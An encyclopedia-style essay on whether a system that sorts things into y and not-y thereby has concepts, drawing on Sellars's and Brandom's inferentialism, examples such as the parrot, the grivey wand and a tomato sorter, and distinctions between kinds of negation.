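# Discrimination without concepts: whether a system can sort things as y and not-y without understanding what it sorts

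## Sorting things and having concepts of them

In psychology and the philosophy of mind, to discriminate is to respond reliably in one way to some things and in another way to others. A smoke alarm does this, and so does a program that moves photographs of dogs into one folder and leaves the rest where they are. People do it too, but they usually also know something about what they are sorting. Someone who picks the ripe tomatoes out of a crate, for example, might know that ripe ones taste sweeter and rot sooner. Philosophers say that such a person has the concept of ripeness. They have long asked whether a system that only sorts things into y and not-y already uses a concept of y, and what it lacks if it does not, though the present formulation of the question is fairly recent.

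In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) attacked the idea of an awareness that needs no concepts but can still justify beliefs. He called this supposed awareness the Given. The essay is based on three lectures, titled "The Myth of the Given", that he gave at the University of London in March of that year. Sellars accepted that people often see that something is so without inferring it, but he rejected the theory that merely having a sensation of red amounts to knowing that something is red. The philosopher Tyler Burge called the essay "the most influential paper of the period", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Wilfrid Sellars*.

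Robert Brandom, who has built much of his own philosophy on Sellars's, complained in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science* (2008) that philosophers had not shared what they had learned about concepts since Gottlob Frege founded modern logic in 1879. The paper circulated as a draft before he published it the next year in his book *Reason in Philosophy*. He addressed it to researchers in artificial intelligence and to people who study cognition in adults, children and animals. On his account, these researchers ask how a creature or a machine manages to think, but an experimenter needs some answer to the philosophers' question of what would count as thinking before she can say what her experiment has found.

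Both men draw on Immanuel Kant, who held that knowledge of the world requires both receptivity, through which things affect us, and spontaneity, through which we bring what affects us under concepts. Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation* (2002), reads Sellars as giving a practical version of this pair of capacities. On this reading, an observer needs a reliable ability to respond differently to different things and the ability to take part in what Sellars called the game of giving and asking for reasons. Most disputes about sorters concern how much the first ability can achieve without the second.

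### Sorting as a mapping

Some notation shows how little discrimination requires. Let S be the set of situations that a system can meet, and R the set of kinds of response that it can give. The system's sorting behaviour is a mapping f from S to R. Two situations s and t belong to the same group when f(s) = f(t). Since every situation gets exactly one kind of response, it falls into exactly one group. If f has the same value for every situation, there is only one group and the system does not discriminate. If f takes two values, there are two groups, and an onlooker may call them "y" and "not-y", though it is harder to say whether the system sorts anything *as* not-y. The mapping does not specify what goes on inside the system, or whether anyone or anything understands what the members of a group have in common.

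Real systems do not always respond consistently, so f idealises a tendency. Brandom calls this tendency a "reliable differential responsive disposition", or responsive disposition for short. It is a stable tendency to give a certain kind of response to a certain kind of stimulus. It is a disposition because it covers situations the system never meets, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

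Brandom's favourite example is a chunk of iron. It rusts in some environments and not in others, so in the most general sense of the word it classifies environments into two kinds, without a sense organ or a purpose. The same chunk also warms up or cools down, and shatters or stays whole. Each of these responsive dispositions divides the same environments differently, and nothing about the iron gives a reason to pick one as *the* way it classifies the world.

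Unlike the iron, a thermostat has a function. In a common older type, a strip of two metals bends as it cools until it closes an electrical contact, which turns on the heating. The device divides situations into those below the set temperature and those above it. Unlike rusting iron, it can also perform its function badly. If the afternoon sun falls on the casing, for example, the heating stays off in a cold room. Whether having a function makes the thermostat's states about anything is a question for theories of content. Brandom still classes thermostats with land mines as "merely irritable devices".

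The third case is a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever something red is in view. Brandom asks his readers to suppose that the bird does this in just the circumstances in which a competent human observer would say the same words. The bird and the observer then have the same mapping f, down to the sound they make. If the observer understands something that the parrot does not, the difference lies in something other than how they sort red things from the rest.

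That argument depends on describing the response in neutral terms. Brandom notes that the vocabulary of physics and biology is enough to describe responsive dispositions, at least in the basic case, where the response is a kind of noise or movement. It is no longer enough if the response is described as "correctly using the word 'red'" or "applying the concept *red*". Such a description already assumes understanding, and the parrot and the observer would no longer share a mapping.

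Discrimination in this sense occurs throughout nature, which is a good reason not to identify it with thought. Anyone who did so would have to count rusting as a mental act. Brandom writes, "Pan-psychism is too high a price to pay for cognitive naturalism", meaning that the wish to explain thought as part of the natural world should not lead anyone to find minds in all of it. Some philosophers accept panpsychism on other grounds. But even they would presumably want to distinguish the rusting of a nail from a chemist's judgement that the nail has rusted, and they cannot do so with the notion of a mapping alone.

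Responsive dispositions still matter, because without them no creature could learn anything by observation. Brandom calls this claim "the trivial thesis of empiricism" because no philosopher of any school has denied it. Sorting with a concept may well be one kind of differential response, in which case the task is to say what distinguishes it from the other kinds. The classical British empiricists proposed that the response must be a sensation. Some recent theorists of information point instead to flexible systems, which learn how to group things. Sellars and Brandom hold that the response must have a role in reasoning.

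### "Classify" and "concept"

Much confusion in this area comes from the words "classify" and "treat." "Classify" can mean no more than responding differently, and in that sense iron classifies air by rusting when the air is damp. It can also mean taking a particular thing *as* being of a general kind, as when someone takes Socrates to be human. Brandom traces this richer sense through the tradition from Aristotle to just before Kant, which saw classifying as the model of all cognition and identified concepts with the general kinds. It is easy to slide from one sense to the other, because even when iron does nothing more than rust, one may say that it "treats" the air as damp.

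It is more tempting to infer concepts from sorting when an animal does the sorting. Hegel remarked that an animal takes a thing as food when it simply eats it. Brandom accepts the phrase but denies that taking something as food in this sense is yet cognitive. His view is easy to accept for a sea anemone but harder for an animal that remembers where it hid its food and passes over one item to get a better one. Such an animal plainly does more than the iron does, but this is because it has further abilities, and one has to find out what they are, since saying that it takes something "as" food does not identify them.

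"Concept" also has two senses. Psychologists often use it for any learned category. If a pigeon learns to peck at photographs that contain a tree, and then pecks correctly at photographs it has never seen, a psychologist may say that the pigeon has a concept of trees. Philosophers more often mean a unit of understanding, whatever a person grasps when she can think about trees at all. In what follows, "concept" has a sense close to the philosophers' and means what a system must grasp to describe a thing rather than merely label it.

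Philosophers disagree about what counts as a concept. In *The Scope of the Conceptual*, Laurence and Margolis (2012) find general agreement only that the components of ordinary adults' conscious beliefs are concepts. When a woman thinks that the left front tyre of her car needs air, for example, LEFT, FRONT and TYRE are all concepts. Theorists disagree about whether concepts are mental representations or abstract meanings, whether adult perception consists of concepts or of something more primitive, and whether animals and children who cannot yet speak have any concepts. No criterion is widely accepted, and Laurence and Margolis observe that the parties sometimes talk at cross-purposes because they leave their criteria unstated.

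Whether a system has a concept can depend on the criterion used, as two from that survey show. Michael Tye seems to count a stored representation as a concept if its owner can reliably use it to recognise the same thing again. For John McDowell, a capacity is conceptual only if its owner can also exercise it in active thinking and examine the reasons behind that thinking. The imaginary parrot recognises red things as reliably as anyone, so it comes close to meeting Tye's criterion, but it does not meet McDowell's at all.

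For this reason, arguing over the word "concept" cannot settle the matter. Two people could agree on every fact about the parrot, including what sets off the squawk, what the bird does next and what it would do under a green lamp, yet disagree about whether it has the concept *red*. They would have nothing left to discover about the parrot, only a choice about how to talk. Brandom accordingly sees little point in fighting over where to set the standard. Others are welcome to set it low, "so as not to be beastly to the beasts", provided they don't go on to draw conclusions that hold only for creatures that meet a higher one. If having the concept *red* means squawking at red things, a parrot that has it may still have no idea that red things are coloured. This condition is easy to break, because a writer can show by experiment that an animal sorts things and then report that it has a concept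 of them.

Even if we agree on how to use the word "concept", we can still ask whether anything follows, for the sorter, from having sorted a thing one way, whether it can treat one classification as ruling out another, and whether it can entertain a classification without endorsing it. Brandom thinks that the abilities behind these questions form at least four layers, and that a creature can have those of a higher layer only if it has those of every layer below. Laurence and Margolis don't assume that a single fundamental line separates the conceptual from the rest, and they leave open that the field may need several distinctions and more words. On either view, whether a pigeon or a program has concepts is too coarse a question.

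### Sentience, sapience and intentional content

Sentience is the capacity for sensation or feeling. A creature is sentient if its pains, or its glimpses of red, feel like something to it. Some authors reserve the word for feelings that are pleasant or unpleasant. Others use it more broadly, for wakefulness and responsiveness. Sellars describes something near this broader notion when he says that certain philosophers equated sensing with being conscious in the way that a kicking newborn is conscious and a man knocked on the head is not. Brandom calls parrots "merely sentient creatures", but his example does not depend on the bird's feelings, and a colour detector with a loudspeaker would serve as well. He says that, for the purposes of Sellars's essay, the difference between a sentient organism and a device that merely responds is not essential for knowledge. Those who think that concepts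 develop from sensations will disagree.

Sapience is the capacity to understand, which includes applying concepts and giving and assessing reasons. The word in this sense does not imply wisdom, and a sapient person can be wrong about nearly everything. In Brandom's account, a sapient observer who says "That's red" differs from the parrot in two ways. She endorses a claim, and so takes on a commitment that others may ask her to justify, and the content of her claim makes it evidence for some claims and against others. She grasps this content through know-how, which is the ability to tell in practice what follows from what she has said and what would count against it. She does not need to be able to recite any rules, and she makes the report simply by looking, without reasoning her way to it.

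A state's intentional content is what the state is about and how it presents that thing, so that the state can be correct or mistaken. "Intentional" here has no special connection with doing things on purpose. The belief that the left front tyre needs air is about a tyre, presents it as short of air, and is mistaken if the tyre is full. Rust on a nail is a sign of damp, but it is not mistaken about anything. Whether sensations have intentional content is less clear. Sellars thinks philosophers can resist crediting them with the kind of aboutness that thoughts have. He points out that philosophers are tempted to do so because "a sensation of a red triangle" looks grammatically just like "a thought of a celestial city". As far as the explanation of perception goes, he thinks, a baby can have the sensation without thereby knowing or believing anything.

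Other philosophers hold that a creature can be in a state with intentional content even if it lacks the concepts needed to say what that content is. They call such content nonconceptual. For example, a dog looking at a mobile phone may see much the same thing as its owner, though it surely has no concept of a mobile phone. As Laurence and Margolis remark, however, this definition of nonconceptual content already relies on some account of what a concept is, so it cannot by itself determine where concepts begin. The example also does not show that the dog sees the phone without any concepts, since it might have simpler ones, such as SHINY or RECTANGULAR.

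## Labels and descriptions

Inferentialists hold that a classification uses a concept only if something follows from it for whoever makes it. Sellars seems to have had this idea at Oxford in the 1930s. Brandom (2006), in *Pragmatism Inferentialism and Modality*, cites an autobiographical sketch in which Sellars recalled thinking then that a theory of concepts should start from "their role in reasoning, rather than supposed origin in experience". In a 1958 essay, Sellars applied this even to words for colours and other perceptible features. He wrote that such a word describes a thing, and doesn't just label it, only because it places the thing in a "space of implications".

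### The wand and the stickers

Brandom illustrates the difference between a label and a description with a made-up property. Suppose someone gives a woman a wand and tells her that its handle lights up if and only if she points it at something grivey. It lights up for speakers, doorknobs and cats, but not for microphones, window shades or dogs. Soon she can sort everything she owns into grivey and not grivey, perhaps without a mistake. She still doesn't know what she has found out about the cat when the handle lights up, so Brandom concludes that "grivey" is only a label for her.

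Even after testing ten thousand objects, she would not know whether grivey things are dangerous, or whether they stay grivey when they get wet. She can conclude that the light would go on again if she pointed the wand at the cat again, and that cats and doorknobs have something in common, so Brandom's claim that nothing follows from calling a thing grivey is a little too strong. But she draws these conclusions from what she knows about wands and lights, and could draw them just as well if the word were "blint", so she has learned nothing about griveyness in particular.

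Brandom's other example shows how a label can become a description. A man has to clear out an attic full of boxes, each with a red, yellow or green sticker. At first he can conclude only that boxes with the same colour share some property. Then he learns that the owner put red stickers on the boxes to throw away, green ones on those to keep, and yellow ones on those she still had to go through. He is no better at telling the colours apart, and the boxes are in the same three groups, but now he knows something about each box. For Brandom, a description is a classification with consequences. These may be practical, as in the attic, or further classifications. Someone who classifies a thing as both a raspberry and red can also classify it as ripe, which neither classification would justify alone, and a ripe raspberry is good to eat.

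On this view, getting better at sorting doesn't bring a system closer to describing. Brandom argues that a learned label is still a label, in reply to theorists who set flexible systems apart because they learn their groupings. He holds the same about systems that can learn any Boolean combination (one formed with "and", "or" and "not") of the features they already detect. Suppose the wand lit up only for things that are grivey and either round or not striped. Its owner would have a more complicated condition to check, but would know no more about what follows when a thing meets it. Brandom calls the result a compound label, which becomes a description only if the combination has corresponding consequences.

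### Circumstances and consequences

According to Brandom, the British philosopher Michael Dummett held that the use of an expression has two sides, the circumstances in which it is appropriate to apply it and the appropriate consequences of applying it. A theory that considers only one side leaves out part of the meaning. The wand's owner knows when to say "grivey" but knows almost nothing about what follows from saying it.

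Two expressions can apply in the same circumstances and still differ in their consequences. Brandom compares "I will write a book about Hegel" with "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". With a slight adjustment to the meaning of "foresee", a speaker can properly assert one sentence exactly when he can properly assert the other. But the first sentence implies that lightning will not strike him dead in the next minute, and the second does not, since people can foresee writing books that they never write. The two sentences therefore have different contents.

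This example shows that circumstances of application are not enough for content, but it doesn't show that content consists in consequences. Brandom himself notes that the difference between the sentences can also be described as a difference in truth conditions, and a philosopher who explains meaning in terms of truth could say that the consequences differ *because* the truth conditions do.

A word can also link circumstances to consequences in a way that some people reject. *Robert Brandom on Concepts* (Blunden, 2011) retells Brandom's example of Oscar Wilde, who answered an accusation of blasphemy by saying that it "is not one of my words". Wilde could presumably tell as well as his accusers which remarks people call blasphemous, but he refused to conclude that such remarks deserve condemnation. If "blasphemy" had only been a label for those remarks, he would have had little reason to avoid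 it.

One can set out the inferentialist argument about sorting as follows:

1. To apply a concept to a thing, in the relevant sense, is to describe it, which means taking it to be a certain way.
2. Nobody can take a thing to be a certain way without some understanding of what being that way amounts to.
3. A reliable disposition to respond to things of a kind does not by itself provide this understanding, as the wand shows.
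4. Only a grasp of what follows from the classification provides it, as the stickers suggest.
5. Therefore a classification applies a concept only if the classifier has some grasp of what follows from it.

Premise 4 is the easiest to dispute. The owner of the wand cannot see or feel griveyness, because all she ever sees is a light. An empiricist could say that this is why she doesn't know what griveyness is, and that she would know if grivey things looked different to her from other things, as red things do. Brandom would reply that the parrot sees red and still lacks the concept, but someone who thinks that concepts grow out of sensations need not agree that the parrot lacks it. The stickers show only that learning the consequences is one way to turn a label into a description, while premise 4 is the stronger claim that there is no other way.

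### Why observation reports need other statements

On Sellars's two-component account, inferentialism applies even to reports of what we see, which we usually make without inferring anything, because an observer needs a place in the game of giving and asking for reasons as well as a responsive disposition. Brandom points out that "noninferential" can describe a report's origin or its content. A report such as "That's red" is noninferential only in its origin, because nobody can understand its content without knowing what it could be a reason for and what could be a reason for it.

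It follows that no language could consist of observation reports alone. Suppose that a tribe called out "red", "sweet" or "cold" whenever they came across something red, sweet or cold, and did nothing else with these words. No call would count for or against another, and nobody could use one as a premise. By the argument above, the calls would be labels rather than reports, so the tribe would not have a language. Brandom compares such a response to "a wheel on which nothing else turns". He thinks the same holds if people report their own sensations, which rules out a popular candidate for a first layer of language on which people could build the rest.

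This conclusion does not imply that every observation depends on a scientific theory. Sellars calls a concept theoretical if people can apply it only by inference, as they do with *gene* and *quark*, and he allows that a language could have no such concepts. People could use every word in that language to report what they see or taste, provided that they also used it in reasoning. Sellars calls the step from a perceived situation to a statement a language-entry move. Adapting Kant, Brandom says that entry moves would be blind without moves from one statement to another, which would themselves be empty without entry moves.

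A story in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* separates the two components in a single speaker. John sells ties, and he can tell green ones from blue ones by looking. After he gets electric lighting, he feels inclined to call some ties green that turn out to be blue in daylight. He learns to say that such a tie "looks green". On Brandom's reading, John is still expressing the disposition that used to lead him to say "It's green", but he no longer endorses the claim. The parrot can't do this, because it can only squawk or keep quiet.

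### Commitment, entitlement and rules

Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, distinguishes the commitment a speaker takes on by asserting something from her entitlement to it. If she says that a tie is green, she commits herself to its being coloured, even if she doesn't think of that. She may be entitled to her claim because she looked at the tie in daylight. She cannot also be entitled to say that it is blue all over, because the two claims are incompatible. A speaker can also be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. For example, a gambler who announces that his horse will win may have no grounds for saying so.

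Because a speaker commits herself, other people can use her claim in a way they cannot use a parrot's squawk. If a reliable parrot squawks "That's red", a listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as he could from a photocell tuned to the right wavelength. Brandom says that the listener relies on a correlation between two events in both cases. If John says that the traffic light is red, the listener can also take John's word for it and use *what John said* as a premise in his own reasoning.

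Commitment and entitlement are normative notions, meaning they concern what someone ought to do or may do. Even a label requires a norm if it can ever be wrong. *On the Way to a Pragmatist Theory of the Categories* (Brandom 2026) distinguishes three ways to specify when a system applies a label. The first lists what has in fact brought on the response, which puts no constraint on the next case. The second specifies what *would* bring it on. By that standard, a parrot that also squawks at green cushions at dusk has made no mistake, because those cushions are among the things that bring on its squawk. The third specifies what *should* bring on the response, and only then can we say that the parrot has mislabelled the cushions. The parrot's norm presumably comes from its trainer.

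A similar difference separates following a rule from merely conforming to one. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity but does not follow it and cannot break it, whereas speakers can and do break the rules of their language. But speakers do not follow a rule by first consulting a statement of it. They would need to understand that statement, and if this meant consulting a further rule, they could never begin.

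Sellars looked for a middle way between merely conforming to a rule and following a statement of it. Auerbach, in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, quotes Sellars's 1974 definition of "pattern-governed" behaviour, which fits a pattern without the agent intending it to. It fits because training has reinforced the tendency to act in line with the pattern and extinguished the tendency to depart from it. A child who learns to say "red" from parents who praise and correct her would be an example. She does more than conform to the pattern, because it helps to explain why she speaks as she does, but she needs no statement of the rule.

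A parrot's training meets this definition too, so pattern-governed behaviour cannot be enough for using a concept. Any difference between the parrot and the child must lie in which patterns they learn. The child also learns to go from "red" to "coloured", to take back "red" when she accepts "green", and eventually to correct other children.

### The four grades

Brandom treats labelling and describing as the two lowest of his four grades of concept use. A creature reaches the third when it can use a description inside a larger sentence without asserting it, especially in an "if" clause. Suppose again that John says, "The traffic light is red." It follows that the traffic facing the light ought to stop. We can also infer that John can see the light, but this follows from his saying it, since the light could have been red with nobody looking. Conditionals separate these two kinds of consequence.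 "If the light is red, the traffic ought to stop" is true, while "If the light is red, John can see it" is a poor inference. The speaker of a conditional does not assert that the light is red, so whatever still follows must come from the content of the sentence rather than the act of asserting it.

A creature that understands "If the red light is on, there is a biscuit in the drawer" will not object when the light is off, or run to the drawer whether or not the light is on. Negation also belongs to the third grade, because it forms new contents that can go into larger sentences. Without such sentences, the force of a message can be clear while its content remains indefinite. Brandom's young son complained about a park sign that showed what looked like a Scottish terrier inside a red circle with a slash through it. He could see that the sign prohibited something, but he wanted to know whether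 it banned Scotties, dogs, pets or all animals.

Brandom also follows Frege in holding that judging comes before entertaining a thought. Descartes had the opposite order, in which we first entertain an idea and then accept or reject it by an act of will. For Brandom and Frege, the ability to entertain a thought without endorsing it is the ability to use it in conditionals. An animal without conditionals would then be unable to consider a route before taking it, at least in the sense of entertaining a proposition about it.

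The highest grade involves what logicians call complex predicates. Take the sentences "Kant admired Rousseau", "Kant admired Kant" and "Rousseau admired Rousseau". The last two each imply that someone admired himself. The first does not, although all three have the same verb with a name on either side. The last two share a pattern in which the same name fills both places. In symbols, if Pxy means that x admired y, then ∃x Pxx implies ∃x∃y Pxy, but not the other way round. To form the concept of a self-admirer, one has to notice what stays the same when one name replaces another throughout the sentence.

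Combining features with "and", "or" and "not" cannot produce concepts of this fourth grade. Boolean combinations correspond to regions in a diagram of overlapping circles, and no such diagram can represent the difference between "Everyone loves someone" and "Someone is loved by everyone". Even elementary arithmetic requires concepts of this grade, because it relies on the thought that every number has another that comes next, or ∀x∃y Successor(x, y).

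The grades form a logical order and are not meant as stages of development. Brandom claims that nothing would count as using a conditional unless its user could also describe, just as nothing would count as castling in a game without a king. If he is right, no experiment could find a creature that has a higher grade but lacks a lower one, and an experimenter who seemed to have found one would have to describe the result differently.

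### Objections and replies

A sceptic may object that this only stipulates a high bar for the word "concept", and Brandom largely concedes the point about the word. He accepts a lower bar if whoever applies the word more widely gives up some of the consequences of applying it, which is Dummett's point applied to "concept" itself. But however we define the word, the man in the attic can do new things once he learns what the stickers are for. Whether that change matters more than, say, the difference between a rigid device and one that learns depends on what one is trying to explain.

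Animals raise a harder problem because they seem to draw practical consequences all the time, as when a rabbit spots a fox and runs for its burrow. Brandom cannot dismiss such cases, because he lists fleeing, pursuing and eating among the things that a classification can make appropriate, and he counts the step to them as practical inference. He also does not think we yet know which nonhuman creatures can describe. But if running from a fox is enough for description, it is hard to see why a thermostat's switching on the heating is not.

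The best reply is probably that a reason works together with other reasons. "Red" supports "ripe" only when combined with "raspberry". If the rabbit runs, freezes or keeps eating depending on how far away the fox is and whether the burrow is close, then its classification of the fox combines with other information and can lead to different actions. A simple thermostat's response to cold has one effect, whatever else is happening in the house.

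This reply would count many animals as describing things, which Sellars may not have wanted. As Brandom reads him, the consequences of a description must include further descriptions. A robot that threw away every box with a red sticker, but could draw no other conclusion about the box, would not meet this requirement. It might well meet the looser requirement in Brandom's attic example, where practical consequences are enough. Inferentialists can therefore disagree about whether rabbits describe things or only label them.

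Another worry is that inferentialists haven't said how many inferences are enough to grasp a concept. A small child may know that red things are coloured and that nothing is red and green all over, but know nothing else that follows from a thing's being red. Brandom replies that grasp of a concept comes in degrees, and that an ornithologist understands the words "icterid" and "passerine" much better than he does. This seems right as far as it goes. A blurred boundary can still have clear cases on both sides, and the parrot clearly lacks the concept because it infers nothing at all from its squawk.

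Sellars also requires that some of the relevant inferences hold in merely possible cases. Suppose that all the boxes with red stickers happen to be dusty. The man in the attic could infer "dusty" from "red" without error, but he could not conclude that a clean box would be dusty if the owner had put a red sticker on it. He could conclude that it would be one to throw away, and only this inference is part of what the sticker means.

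What follows from a belief depends on what else one believes, so the unit of meaning seems to be a whole theory, a problem Brandom himself states in a passage Blunden quotes. Two people who disagree about anything to do with copper would then draw different conclusions from "This is copper", and it would be unclear how they could share the concept. An inferentialist can answer that the content of a claim depends on what its speaker has committed herself to, even if she has not worked all of it out. A chemist and a plumber who call a pipe copper take on the same commitment, though the chemist knows more about what it involves. This answer needs a good account of the norms that determine what speakers are committed to.

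Those norms are also at issue in the objection that an inference may be just another responsive disposition. A system might go into one inner state when it faces something red, and that state might regularly bring on a second, which the system also enters when it faces something green or blue. The system would only be responding to its own state as it earlier responded to the light, but it would seem to have inferred "coloured" from "red".

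Brandom comes close to accepting this. In a note he says that the conclusions a creature learns to draw are responses to combinations of the fairly lasting states that its earlier responses have produced. Inference would then be a special organisation of dispositions, in which states persist, combine and jointly lead to new ones. It is hard to see why an engineer could not build a system organised this way.

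Brandom can add that an inference, unlike a disposition, can be good or bad. A man who regularly goes from "It's a mushroom" to "It's safe to eat" has a reliable disposition but reasons badly. Sellars also knew the view that what passes for inference from content is often mere association disguised by "stolen 'therefores'", but he rejected it, holding that rules of inference are essential to meaning.

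But rejecting the view does not explain what makes a transition subject to a rule. Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains the moves and transitions on which his theory of meaning depends. Blunden similarly complains that Brandom takes norms as given and shows no interest in their history, sociology or psychology. An inferentialist could try to explain the norms through training and the dispositions it produces. Describing would then differ from labelling in how a system's responses are organised, and one could investigate how much of that organisation a given animal or machine has. If she takes the norms as basic instead, she can draw a sharper line between describing and labelling, but she still has to explain why the norms apply to a child and not to the parrot, when both were taught.

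## What it takes to sort something as not-y

A child who takes back "red" once she accepts "green" treats one classification as ruling out another. A two-way sorter doesn't necessarily have this ability, even though it seems to sort as not-y whatever it doesn't sort as y. "Sort as not-y" can mean at least five different things: giving no response, giving a dedicated rejecting response, applying a contrary, denying a claim, and applying a negated concept.

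A machine might sort tomatoes with a camera above a conveyor belt and a gate that opens for red ones. When a green one comes along, the machine doesn't respond and the gate stays shut. The same happens when the belt is empty or when a red tomato arrives during a power cut. Brandom's grivey wand works the same way. Its light stays off when the woman points it at a dog, but also when she points it at nothing or the battery has run out.

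Silence can become a signal if somebody is listening for a sound. In *Razonamiento Animal*, Morales Ladrón de Guevara (2011) imagines two prairie dogs on guard outside a burrow. If one calls the alarm and the other stays silent, the animals inside get conflicting signals, because a guard's silence normally means it is safe outside. He adds that the animals inside must know that both guards are equally reliable and that the quiet one is still alive. Likewise, the wand's owner would have to check the battery before she could learn anything from an unlit handle.

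Adding a nozzle that blows unwanted objects off the belt gives the machine a dedicated rejecting response, so an onlooker can tell a rejected tomato from an empty belt. The engineer needs only a sensor that detects whether anything is on the belt, and a circuit that fires the nozzle when this sensor is on and the colour sensor is off. She could fit the wand with a second bulb in much the same way that would light up for dogs and window shades. Engineers call a component that switches on when its input is off a NOT gate, but the name does not make its output a negation. In Brandom's terms, the second bulb only adds a compound label.

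A sorter applies a contrary of red if it classifies the tomato as green, because green excludes red. To do this it has to detect green, whereas the nozzle circuit needs only the absence of red. If a blue toy fell onto the belt, the nozzle would fire, but a green detector would not respond. The sorter must also treat green as excluding red, which takes more than having two bulbs that never light up together.

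Someone who *denies* that the tomato is red needs a claim to reject, but she doesn't need to propose another colour. If one packer says "That one's red" and another shakes her head, she has taken a position on what he said, and he can ask for her reasons. According to an article on negation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle divided declarative sentences into affirmations and denials, which affirm or deny something about something. The wand cannot deny anything, even with a second bulb, because it cannot take up a claim that someone has made.

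Finally, a person can think of the tomato as *not red*, using a negated concept formed by applying an operator, negation, to the concept *red*. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman (2024), who study how children acquire negation, mention that such an operator could combine with whole propositions or with predicates, and could work on truth values or on sets. They also point out that a child needs both the concept of negation and a word for it before she can express it. Someone who has the operator can apply it to any concept she has, unlike the nozzle circuit, which works only for red. A packer who understands "not red" will therefore also understand "not bruised" the first time she hears it.

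The woman with the wand can do all of this because she speaks a language. She can deny that the dog is grivey and ask a friend to put everything that is not grivey in the hall. She uses negation correctly, but she applies it to a label, so she knows no more about the things in the hall than about the rest.

### Complements and domains

Let D be a domain and Y the set of things in D that are y. If negation works on sets, the things that are not y form the complement D \ Y, which is everything in D except the members of Y. The complement can change when D changes, even if Y stays the same. Suppose the only red things in the shed are ripe tomatoes. If D contains just the tomatoes, the things that are not red are the unripe ones. If D contains everything in the shed, they also include the crates and the forklift truck.

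People usually limit the domain, the set of things to be sorted, without noticing. A tomato packer told to "throw out everything that isn't red" throws out the tomatoes that aren't red but leaves the forklift. The linguist Seuren holds that negation in natural language "selects different complements under different conditions", and uses such restrictions on the domain to explain many of its peculiarities.

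A detector can't use common sense to limit what it sorts, so its not-y group depends on what people expose it to. In the notation used earlier, the detector sorts a set S of situations, and its not-y group is everything in S outside the y group. Two wands might sort everything in the woman's house the same way but everything outside it differently. As long as the belt carries only tomatoes, the gate's staying shut could equally mean *unripe*, *not red* or *not one of the tomatoes we sell*. Choosing one of these meanings requires something besides the machine's record so far, such as what it would do in other cases or what the growers bought it for.

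Contraries often have a narrower domain than negation. *Healthy* and *ill*, for example, cover all living things but nothing else. Morales Ladrón de Guevara illustrates a point of Aristotle's with Santa Claus. "Santa Claus is healthy" and "Santa Claus is ill" are both false, because Santa Claus does not exist. But exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true, so "It is not the case that Santa Claus is healthy" is true.

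### The immune system

The human immune system is a harder case than the tomato machine, because biologists regularly say that it tells self from non-self. T cells, a kind of white blood cell, carry receptors that the body assembles largely at random. While these cells mature in the thymus gland, they come into contact with fragments of the body's own proteins, and many of the cells that bind strongly to such a fragment die. Together, the surviving cells can bind a huge variety of other fragments, including some from viruses that neither the person nor any ancestor has encountered.

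Each T cell responds to fragments of certain shapes, and these are mostly foreign because the cells that responded to the body's own fragments have been removed. No part of this process detects foreignness as such. What counts as non-self therefore depends on which proteins the thymus contained. Some cells in the thymus make small amounts of proteins, such as insulin, that otherwise occur only in particular organs. When the gene that controls this production is defective, developing T cells are not exposed to these proteins in time, so more T cells that react to the body's own proteins survive, and some later attack the person's glands.

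Natural killer cells, another kind of white blood cell, seem to come closer to detecting a *not*, because they can respond to something missing. Healthy cells display certain molecules on their surface that inhibit a natural killer cell when it touches them. Some viruses and tumours make a cell lose these molecules. The inhibition then stops, and the natural killer cell may destroy the other cell if it also receives activating signals. The tomato machine's nozzle likewise fires when one signal is present and another is absent.

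T cells are also a problem for the argument that a rabbit describes a fox, and doesn't just label it, because the rabbit's response combines with other information and can lead to different actions. Before a T cell attacks, it usually needs a signal from another cell as well as the fragment. If it gets the fragment alone, it may stop responding altogether. So its response also combines with other information and can have different results. Either T cells describe viruses, or this kind of combination is not enough for description. The second is surely more plausible, so the argument about the rabbit is incomplete.

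The immune system has no way of treating one classification as a reason to give up another. Some T cells suppress attacks by other immune cells. When they succeed, the attack ends, but no judgment about whether the target was foreign has been revised, because the system never made a claim that it could withdraw.

### Negation without denial

Negation cannot simply be the act of denying, because people can use it without denying anything. Suppose that before the first tomato arrives, a foreman in a packing shed tells a new packer, "If it is not red, stop the belt." His order contains a negation, but he hasn't denied anything. Nobody has claimed that any tomato is red, and he has no view himself about whether one is.

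Brandom takes this kind of argument from the British philosopher Peter Geach, who found it in Frege. Geach was replying to philosophers who thought that people who call something good are commending it, not describing it. He revived the old verb "macarize", which means to call someone happy, and asked why we shouldn't also say that "She is happy" macarizes her without describing her. But a person can say "If she is happy, then John should be glad" without macarizing anyone. So "happy" must contribute something to the content of that sentence, and "not" must likewise contribute something to the content of the foreman's order.

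From "If it is not red, the belt should stop" and "It is not red", the packer can infer that the belt should stop. This inference is valid only if "It is not red" has the same content in both premises. But she denies that the item is red only when she asserts the sentence by itself, so the shared content cannot be her denial.

Brandom thinks it repeats the mistake to reply that she first *supposes* that the tomato is not red, where supposing is a separate attitude from asserting and denying. We take attitudes to complete contents, and what needs explaining is how the content of "It is not red" can be part of a larger one. In his view, an extra attitude can't replace conditionals, just as denial can't replace negation.

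An engineer could wire the machine to stop the belt whenever something that isn't red arrives. The machine might then stop the belt in the same cases as the packer would. But she understands the condition before anything meets it, and she can ask whether the foreman wants her to stop for orange tomatoes too. If he changes the order to "If it is not red and not orange, stop the belt", she can follow it at once, but the machine would have to be rewired.

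According to Brandom, any creature that can describe things can treat "green" as a reason against "red", even without conditionals. With conditionals and a negation operator, it can also *say* that one excludes the other, as in "If it is green, it is not red". Brandom calls creatures "rational" if they can only treat classifications as reasons, and "logical" if they can also put these relations into words.

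### Brandom's incompatibility semantics

In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), his John Locke Lectures, Brandom tried to explain entailment and negation in terms of incompatibility. Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. A claim p entails a claim q when everything incompatible with q is also incompatible with p. In Brandom's example, being a donkey entails being a mammal because whatever rules out being a mammal also rules out being a donkey. On this theory, what a claim excludes determines its content. Buddhist philosophers developed a different form of this idea many centuries earlier.

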